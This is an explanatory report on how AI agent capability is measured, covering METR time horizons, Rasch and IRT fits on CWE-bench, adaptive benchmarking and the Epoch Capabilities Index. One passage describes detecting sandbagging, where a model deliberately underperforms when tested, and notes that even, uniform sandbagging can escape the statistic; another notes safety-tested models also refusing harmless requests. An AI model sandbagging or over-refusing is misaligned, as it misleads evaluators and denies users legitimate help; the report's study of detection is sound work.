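P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the agent's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task.

METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from human working time, so it can fit each agent separately. Adding or dropping other agents doesn't change an agent's horizon, whereas it can on an IRT scale centered on the average agent. The scale is also in units of time, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, although that doesn't mean the agent is twice as able.

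On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. Kwa and colleagues supported this choice by showing that a linear function of the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

Some tasks are near-copies of each other, such as making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one. METR groups these into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The fitting program then looks for the values of h and the slope that maximize

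Σ weight × [s × ln P + (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)]

where s is the share of attempts at a task that the agent passed. This score punishes confident mistakes. A task that the agent always fails contributes about −0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success and −4.6 if it predicted 99%, which makes the fit sensitive to unexpected failures on very easy tasks.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results. The program draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval. Drawing whole families first accounts for an agent's tendency to pass or fail related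 tasks together.

### GPT-5 as an example

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at two hours and 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes from METR's report. These two numbers determine the whole curve. METR gives the horizon at any success rate p as

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. With times in minutes, this means that 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/slope), and therefore

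slope = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, slope × (ln 137 − ln 480) is about −1.02, which gives a predicted chance of success of 26%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Human time of task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve falls gently, with success dropping from 80% to 20% as human time grows about 30-fold, from 25 minutes to twelve and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon is a poor guide to which tasks one can safely leave to the model, because it fails one task in five even at 25 minutes. Extending the formula to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

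The curve is also flatter than a constant error rate would produce. If GPT-5 had the same independent chance of failing for each minute of human work a task requires, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply 88% success at 25 minutes and 9% at eight hours. GPT-5 does worse than this on short tasks and, according to the fitted curve, better on long ones, probably because tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in difficulty for an agent.

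### What a 50% success rate consists of

METR's results for individual tasks support this explanation. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

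Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for tasks drawn at random from a specified collection. The success curve gives the agent's average chance of success on the tasks in that collection that take people time t, and the horizon is the value of t at which this average equals a chosen success rate. Two agents with the same horizon can therefore succeed on different tasks, and the same agent can have a different horizon on another collection.

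The mixture also limits how much retrying helps. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest. With three attempts per task, it would be expected to complete 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every task had a 50% chance per attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, it could not complete more than two-thirds.

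### Tasks without a measured time

METR has no usable human time for some tasks, because nobody attempted them under timed conditions or all timed attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible, but many of these people were METR staff or worked under looser conditions, so their times did not count as measurements.

A researcher then estimates the human time, sometimes with advice from an expert. The evidence includes times from informal runs done to check the task and times for similar tasks. In 2025, METR used such estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 data rely on an expert's estimate. METR's own analysis suggests that four in five estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

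This matters more because the tasks with estimated times are concentrated at the long end of the scale, where the strongest agents' horizons now lie.

### Longer tasks for stronger agents

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scorer was faulty, or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the old suite. METR also moved the tests to Inspect, a software framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, which affected the results less than the change of tasks did.

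METR then measured 14 models again, including these five:

| Model | Horizon on 2025 suite | Horizon on January 2026 suite | 95% interval, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

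GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with no change to the language model. If its slope stayed at 0.815, its predicted success on an eight-hour task would rise from 26% to 34%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals, so the two sets of results don't conflict, but anyone comparing two agents' horizons should check that both come from the same suite.

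The larger suite also soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

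METR needed longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take about 160 hours of skilled work, so timing people on 16 such tasks would take more hours than all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined. About half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and a failed attempt at a week-long task could waste a week's pay. Testers must also find qualified people who are free for that long.

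METR's next major update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks that require judgment and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Estimating human time makes it possible to include tasks that would be too expensive to time routinely, but it ties the difficulty ratings less closely to observed human performance. A rating of 40 hours could be a measurement, based on four people who took about that long, or an expert's prediction.

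The latest horizon estimate comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one work week. If this refers to the usual 50% success rate, the horizon is roughly 40 hours, whereas the January suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The figure is second-hand and rounded, and it probably relies more on estimated human times than GPT-5's horizon did. It is good evidence that agents have outgrown the January suite, but it is not precise enough to rank one leading agent above another.

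## Difficulty inferred from agents' results

Item response theory can rate the difficulty of a 40-hour task without timing anyone on it. It starts from a response matrix, a table that records which agents succeeded on which tasks. The rating, called latent difficulty, is high for tasks that few agents complete. It describes how hard a task is for those agents, and people may find the same task much easier or harder.

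### Fitting the Rasch model to CWE-bench

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) applied this method to 250 computer security tasks. Each task gives an agent the code of a real open-source program in which the researchers have planted vulnerabilities. The agent gets a description of the threats the program faces, but no hint of the type, location or number of vulnerabilities. It has an hour to find and repair them. An attempt passes only if the repaired program blocks the researchers' attacks and still works normally.

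Eleven agents attempted every task four times. The response matrix therefore has 2,750 cells, each holding a number of passes from zero to four. The Rasch model needs 261 numbers, an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. Together they give the chance of success, P, in every cell, and the model then predicts the number of passes:

passes ~ Binomial(4, P)

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. In the basic procedure, a program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero. It raises the ability of any agent that passed more often than the current values predict, and raises the difficulty of any task that agents passed less often than predicted. It repeats this until the predicted number of passes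 for each agent and each task matches the actual number. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then fixed the scale by setting the average ability to zero.

The fit ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates, but it also puts agents and tasks on the same scale. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues drew a success curve for each of three tiers of agents and read off P, the chance of success on the task of median difficulty. The last column of the table converts P into a distance on the scale, ln(P / (1 − P)).

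| Tier | Agents | Success on the median task | Ability minus median difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 1.21 |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% | 0.45 |
| Lower | GLM 5.3, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max | 42% | −0.32 |

These distances also determine the predicted success rates at any other difficulty. On a task where a top-tier agent has a 50% chance, a middle-tier agent should have about 32% and a lower-tier agent about 18%. The top-tier agents' confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain.

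In the fit, 66 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so it should fail them more often than not. Across 300 bootstrap refits, the 95% interval for the number of such tasks was 48 to 78.

### Tasks that every agent fails

All eleven agents failed the same 20 of the 250 tasks on every attempt, which gave each of those tasks 44 failures. A smaller example shows the problem with estimating the difficulty of such a task by program. Suppose three agents with known abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each make four attempts.

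| Passes in 12 attempts | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | no finite value |

If no agent passes a task, a difficulty of 10 fits the results better than 5, and 100 fits better still, because a harder task makes the failures more probable. The estimate therefore increases without limit.

The failures do set a lower bound on difficulty. If the difficulty in this example were below about 1.5, the chance of at least one success in the 12 attempts would be more than 95%. That bound is only half a unit above the best agent's ability. The same calculation for CWE-bench, with each agent assigned its tier's ability, puts the 20 unsolved tasks at least two units above the top tier. A top-tier agent's chance of completing one of them on each attempt could be as high as 12% or practically zero. The tasks can be solved, because the researchers accepted a task only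 if their own reference repair passed.

Fitting programs often report a finite difficulty even for tasks that no agent solved, because they include a prior, an assumption about how difficulties are distributed before any results come in. The prior largely determines how far above the strongest agent these tasks are placed, so that distance shouldn't be read as a measurement. The count of 66 hard tasks is more reliable, because the 20 unsolved tasks count as hard whatever their estimated difficulties.

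### Which agents are in the table

Anything that makes the tested agents fail raises a task's latent difficulty, even if it is unrelated to skill. Eight of the eleven CWE-bench agents used the same scaffold, OpenCode, so if it handled one programming language badly, tasks in that language would look hard for agents in general. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also counted an attempt as a failure when the language model's provider declined the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. A task could therefore get a high difficulty rating partly because its wording tends to set off filters.

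Eleven test-takers is also very few. Exam boards fit their models to thousands of people, and even a couple of hundred language models can be too few to estimate slopes reliably. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight chatbot safety benchmarks, which mostly check whether a language model refuses harmful requests. They randomly split the language models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, those items kept on average only 28% of their slope on one benchmark and 38% on another, which suggests that their steep slopes in the first half were mostly luck.

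Adding priors that pull extreme values back toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend such priors as standard practice for tests with so few test-takers. They also found that slopes within each benchmark varied about tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes on all eight benchmarks. With only eleven agents, however, a somewhat wrong Rasch fit is probably better than 250 separate slopes that are mostly noise.

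The Rasch model does not fit the CWE-bench results perfectly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar pass rates, 64.2% and 67.1%, so the model predicts that they will have similar numbers of tasks that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail. But GPT-6 Astra had 44 such tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 had 66, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra seems to be more consistent across attempts than the Rasch model predicts, so retrying a task it failed is less likely to help.

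A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test-taker's pattern of passes and failures is, given their estimated ability. An agent that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones gets a suspicious value even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a language model behaves differently because it is being tested. They instructed language models to answer with extreme caution, either on every item or only on some. The statistic detected at least 80% of the cases where the instruction applied to only some items, while also flagging 10% of ordinary language models. A language model that changes its behavior evenly across all items can still produce a plausible pattern, so detecting the change requires comparing its results with an earlier estimate of its ability.

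### Clustered and spread difficulties

Once a fit has placed tasks on the scale, the tester can choose which ones to keep. The choice depends on how wide a range of agents the test has to cover. The standard error of an ability estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is roughly

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

The table below compares two tests of 100 tasks, all with a slope of 1. In one test every task has difficulty 0, and in the other the difficulties are evenly spaced from −5 to 5.

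| Agent's ability | Standard error, tasks clustered at 0 | Standard error, tasks spread from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The clustered test is clearly better than the spread test for agents near 0 and about equal at 2, but it is poor at 4, where it would need four times as many tasks to be as precise. The spread test is never very precise, but its precision hardly changes across the range.

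A tester who only needs to know whether agents have passed one level should cluster tasks around it, but following several generations of agents requires tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some well above the current best agent. A response matrix estimates the difficulty of those hardest tasks least accurately. CWE-bench has room for stronger agents, but the relative difficulty of 20 of its hardest tasks is unknown, so its scale becomes imprecise not far above Claude Opus 5.5's level.

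### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test gets around this trade-off by giving each agent different tasks. It starts with a rough estimate of the agent's ability and runs the task that is most informative at that level. It raises the estimate after a pass or lowers it after a failure, then runs the most informative remaining task for the new estimate. It repeats this until it has run a fixed number of tasks or the standard error is small enough. Because the ability estimates take into account the tasks' fitted difficulties and slopes, two agents' estimates are on the same scale even if they attempted entirely different tasks.

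In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built such a test, called Fluid Benchmarking, for six well-known collections of questions. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each collection, using the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, each at 61 to 94 saved points in its training, so the test had to work for every level from near-random guessing to full ability.

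To find out where any improvement came from, Hofmann and colleagues compared three methods. Two drew questions at random, with one reporting accuracy and the other an IRT ability. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, chose questions adaptively and also reported an IRT ability. They used each result to predict a language model's rank on a different benchmark meant to measure the same skill. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

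| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions predicted rank almost as well as 500 random questions scored by accuracy. With 100 questions, most of the improvement came from reporting an ability estimate from item response theory (IRT) instead of accuracy, and less came from choosing the questions adaptively.

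Adaptive selection mattered more for noise. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a language model's score varied between successive checkpoints. With 500 questions, the variation was 10.2 for random selection scored by accuracy, 10.9 for random selection scored by IRT, and 4.9 for adaptive selection. The adaptive test also almost never used questions with a wrong answer key. In one collection, 100 randomly selected questions included 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. Strong language models tend to fail a mislabeled question about as often as weak ones, so the question has a flat slope and provides little information.

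The number of questions needed also varied. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping the test once its standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighboring language models on a public leaderboard. One model needed about 20 questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive tests of chatbot safety have produced similar savings. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyzed six benchmarks and aimed for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full test. Wherever they could reach that target, adaptive selection cut the cost by at least 80%.

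However, if a language model is stronger than any in the original table, the test quickly moves it to the questions that none of the original models answered correctly. These questions all share the same maximum difficulty, so the test has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues advise refitting regularly with new results.

### When each task is an agent run

These experiments used single questions, which are cheap to run and available in the thousands, while agent tasks are more expensive and scarcer. One CWE-bench attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87 on average, or about $3,900 for its full 1,000 attempts, and testing all eleven agents cost about $19,600. Adaptive testing could therefore save much more money per agent, but someone must first pay to test a set of agents on every task. A set of 250 tasks also contains few near any one agent's ability, and once an adaptive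 test has used those, it has to use less informative ones.

Adaptive testing also takes longer, because the choice of each task depends on the previous result. Fifty one-hour attempts can finish in an hour if they all run at once, but take about two days if they run one after another. Running them in five batches of ten, with a new estimate after each batch, would take about five hours and lose only some of the benefit of adapting.

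The most informative task may not provide the most information per dollar. Suppose a task at the agent's threshold costs $10 to run, an easier one two units below costs $2, and both have a slope of 1. The first provides 0.25 units of information and the second about 0.10, so the easier task provides about twice as much per dollar. An adaptive test for agents should therefore divide each task's information by its expected cost when choosing which task to run.

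METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that running a new task is usually a better use of money than repeating one. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so a second attempt at one of those tasks would have added almost no information. Under the IRT formula, by contrast, a second attempt at a task is as informative as a first attempt at another with the same difficulty and slope.

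### Whole benchmarks as test items

IRT can also work with much coarser data. Most published results give only a language model's overall score on a benchmark, and few language models have taken the same set of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by treating each benchmark as a single item. The research group Epoch AI uses the approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each language model one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

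expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the two-parameter model with a benchmark's average score in place of a single task's chance of success.

Like any IRT scale, this one needs anchors. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other language model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

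Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still behave very differently. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

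Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. On that reading, ARC-AGI is like the clustered test and WeirdML is like the spread-out one. ARC-AGI sharply separates language models near 145, but a model at 120 would score less than 1% on it, compared with about 12% on WeirdML.

A steep slope can also mislead someone watching a single benchmark. The same underlying improvement, from 140 to 150 on the index, raises the expected score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML.

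### From best fit to probabilities

Ho and colleagues fitted their original version by least squares, minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Least squares gives one best estimate per language model but no natural measure of its uncertainty.

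Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version in 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between language models, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version starts with broad priors for every capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to work out which combinations of values are plausible. A language model's index is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of those values.

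The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(μ(1 − μ))

where "noise" is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around 50%, they scatter by only 6 around 90%.

These intervals assume that the formula is right. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection is sound, although on a given benchmark each extra point does multiply the odds of success by a constant, about 1.23 for ARC-AGI. That constant comes from the chosen formula, and the data do not show that going from 130 to 140 is as large an advance in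 any broader sense as going from 140 to 150.

### Linking language models that never took the same test

Overlapping results let the index compare language models that share no benchmark. Suppose language model A has taken only benchmark X and scored 50%, while B has taken only benchmark Y and scored 73%. A third language model, C, has taken both and scored 73% on X and 50% on Y. If both slopes are 1, C's capability is one unit above X's difficulty and equal to Y's, so Y is one unit harder than X. A's capability equals X's difficulty, and B's is one unit above Y's, so B is two units more capable than A. The formula predicts that B would score about 88% on X.

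The comparison depends entirely on C. If C's developer trained it heavily for Y, and C would otherwise have scored 27% there, then Y is really two units harder than X, and B is three units above A. An error in one linking result therefore shifts the ability estimates of other language models. More links reduce the effect of such errors, so Epoch AI leaves out any language model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

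Some links are less reliable than others because only some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own consistent tests. The rest come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different language models. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* says. Since the program fits all the scores together, new results can slightly change the index of a language model that nobody has retested.

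Links to the hardest benchmarks are especially weak. Most language models score close to zero on a new benchmark, where the curve is nearly flat and small differences in score affect the estimates far too much. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between scoring 1% and scoring 2% equals seven index points. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. This is a milder version of the problem with tasks that every agent fails, and it eases once stronger language models score clearly above zero.

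### One ability or several

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe what a language model can do. Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing predicted benchmark scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple formula. However, the errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They treat this as weak evidence that the two developers concentrated on different skills.

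The assumption that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty is much harder to defend when the results include people, because the order of difficulty can differ between people and language models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models show the opposite pattern.

One refit of the index therefore added groups of people to the language models and gave every test-taker four abilities. It replaced slope × capability with a sum of the four abilities, weighted differently for each benchmark. The abilities corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores far better than a single ability did. The separate ability for long tasks is the important result for agents,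 because a high overall index could come mainly from scientific knowledge.

The four abilities are less certain than this suggests. Only about 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities unless the researchers added assumptions. These included that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a family of language models tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the language models differently on the ability for agent tasks. The weighted sum also lets a strong skill make up for a missing one, which is unrealistic for an agent that knows the science but cannot operate the software. A version that required every skill failed to settle on any answer.

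Results for individual questions give a program much more data. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from Hofmann's institute, Ai2, fits several abilities to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis produced the same two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, each time Ai2 repeated it. That is more stable than the four-ability index, but the abilities such a fit can find depend partly on the benchmarks. Ten of the 16 came from a suite of safety tests, and the other six tested reasoning. Including many agent tasks might well have produced a third ability.

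BenchMIRT also found that more capable language models score lower on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In this setup, a language model scores well by refusing or failing to answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar conflict among their safety tests, where language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. One ability explained only 47% of the variance across their eight benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77%.

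It is harder to say how many abilities CWE-bench measures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided its tasks into ten classes of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led in three classes, Gemini 4 Argon led in two, Muse Wonder led in one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for the lead in the tenth. But some classes have fewer than 20 tasks, and the four agents' overall pass rates are within three percentage points of one another, so chance alone could produce several changes of leader between classes.

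The comparison of individual tasks has the same weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never completed, and GPT-6 Astra completed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An agent with a 16% chance of success per attempt fails all four attempts about half the time, so some of these 50 differences reflect luck rather than skill. Distinguishing luck from skill would take more attempts per task or many more agents, and both are expensive at several dollars an attempt.

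## Difficulty predicted before agents are run

A response matrix can be used to estimate difficulty only for tasks that agents have already attempted, and the attempts are expensive. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, at $350 to $500. Someone designing a new benchmark has no results yet but must decide which tasks to keep and whether any are hard enough for the strongest agents. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) estimate that ten rollouts, or agent runs, on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens, while having language models read the tasks and predict their difficulty would use about four million.

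### Experts' time estimates

The simplest way to predict a task's difficulty is to ask an expert, and SWE-bench Verified includes an expert estimate for every task. Each task is a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent must change the code so that a set of tests passes. Before releasing the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had professional developers screen a larger pool of tasks. There were 93 developers, and three reviewed each task, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer familiar with the codebase would take to fix the issue, choosing from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The final label was the majority choice or, if there was none, the median.

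The labels form a coarse scale, since 39% of the tasks fall in the first band, 52% in the second, and only three tasks in the last. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) compares the labels with the results of the 30 best public submissions. It also flags tasks with overspecified tests, which check for details that are not in the issue. In the table below, the rates for all tasks are weighted averages of the other two columns.

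| Estimated time | Tasks | Share flagged | Success, all tasks | Success, unflagged tasks | Success, flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 86% | 93% | 41% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 72% | 85% | 32% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 38% | 68% | 16% |

The developers ordered the bands correctly by difficulty. But the success rate falls by 48 percentage points from the shortest band to the longest across all tasks, and by only 25 among unflagged tasks, so about half of the apparent rise in difficulty may come from unfair tests. Agents did worse on flagged tasks in the shortest band than on unflagged tasks in the longest, although the latter group has only 19 tasks.

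The labels are less reliable as measurements in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's first time-horizon paper, assigned 3.9 minutes to tasks in the shortest band, roughly the geometric mean of one and 15 minutes. When METR timed people on four of these tasks, they averaged 32.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The developers' estimates may still have been right for the engineer they had in mind, because METR's testers had never seen the code. The gap is also within the range METR had found between contractors and maintainers. The uncorrected estimates made weaker agents' time horizons too short.

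Difficulty labels can also go out of date when models train on the problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that language models that saw the problems during training are more likely to solve them. If an agent has memorized a repair, the task is easy for it, no matter how long it would take an engineer.

A program can imitate the experts cheaply. *SWE-smith* (2025) trained a language model on 1,699 of the developers' labels. Given an issue and its reference solution, the model matched the developers' choice among three time bands 75.3% of the time. Because it learned from the developers' opinions, it would reproduce any mistakes they shared.

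### Rating what a task demands

A time estimate doesn't explain why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

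Each scale has a written rubric from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three example questions at every level. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

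To measure a language model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that rate at least as high on that scale as on any other, because the model might fail the rest for an unrelated reason. They fit a success curve to the results and take the model's ability to be the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, they estimated an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge from 3,785 questions.

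This ability is a difficulty threshold on a scale that doesn't depend on which other models took the test, and the ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions either. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would cut Llama's accuracy from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

The ratings can also predict success on new questions. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from benchmarks used in training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of training. The calibration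 error, which is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, was about one percentage point on the benchmarks used in training and about four on those left out.

Researchers have barely tried this method on multi-step environments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adaptive decisions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which analyzes the scores of 21 language models, notes that its questions are text-only and allow no external tools, and that it has no scale for agentic skills. No question is rated above level 5, and the best models have passed that level on every scale, so the estimates of their abilities are extrapolated.

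The same analysis describes a weakness in measuring one ability at a time. Suppose a question needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model is at level 6 in formal sciences but level 1 in natural sciences. It will probably fail for lack of natural-science knowledge, but the failure will lower its score in formal sciences. Long agent tasks combine many demands, so this could happen often.

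### Predicting difficulty from the code and tests

Ge and colleagues built a predictor for coding agents. They used public results from SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (making programs run faster). They first fitted the Rasch model to obtain a latent difficulty for each task.

They then described each task numerically in two ways. The first was a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 read the issue, reference solution and tests, and rated features such as the specialized knowledge required and how hard a repair would be to verify. An agent built on GPT-5.4 explored the codebase without attempting the task, and rated the codebase's size and how widely the repair was likely to spread across it. The second was an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text.

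Finally, they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, to find the weights that best reproduce the latent difficulties:

predicted difficulty = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

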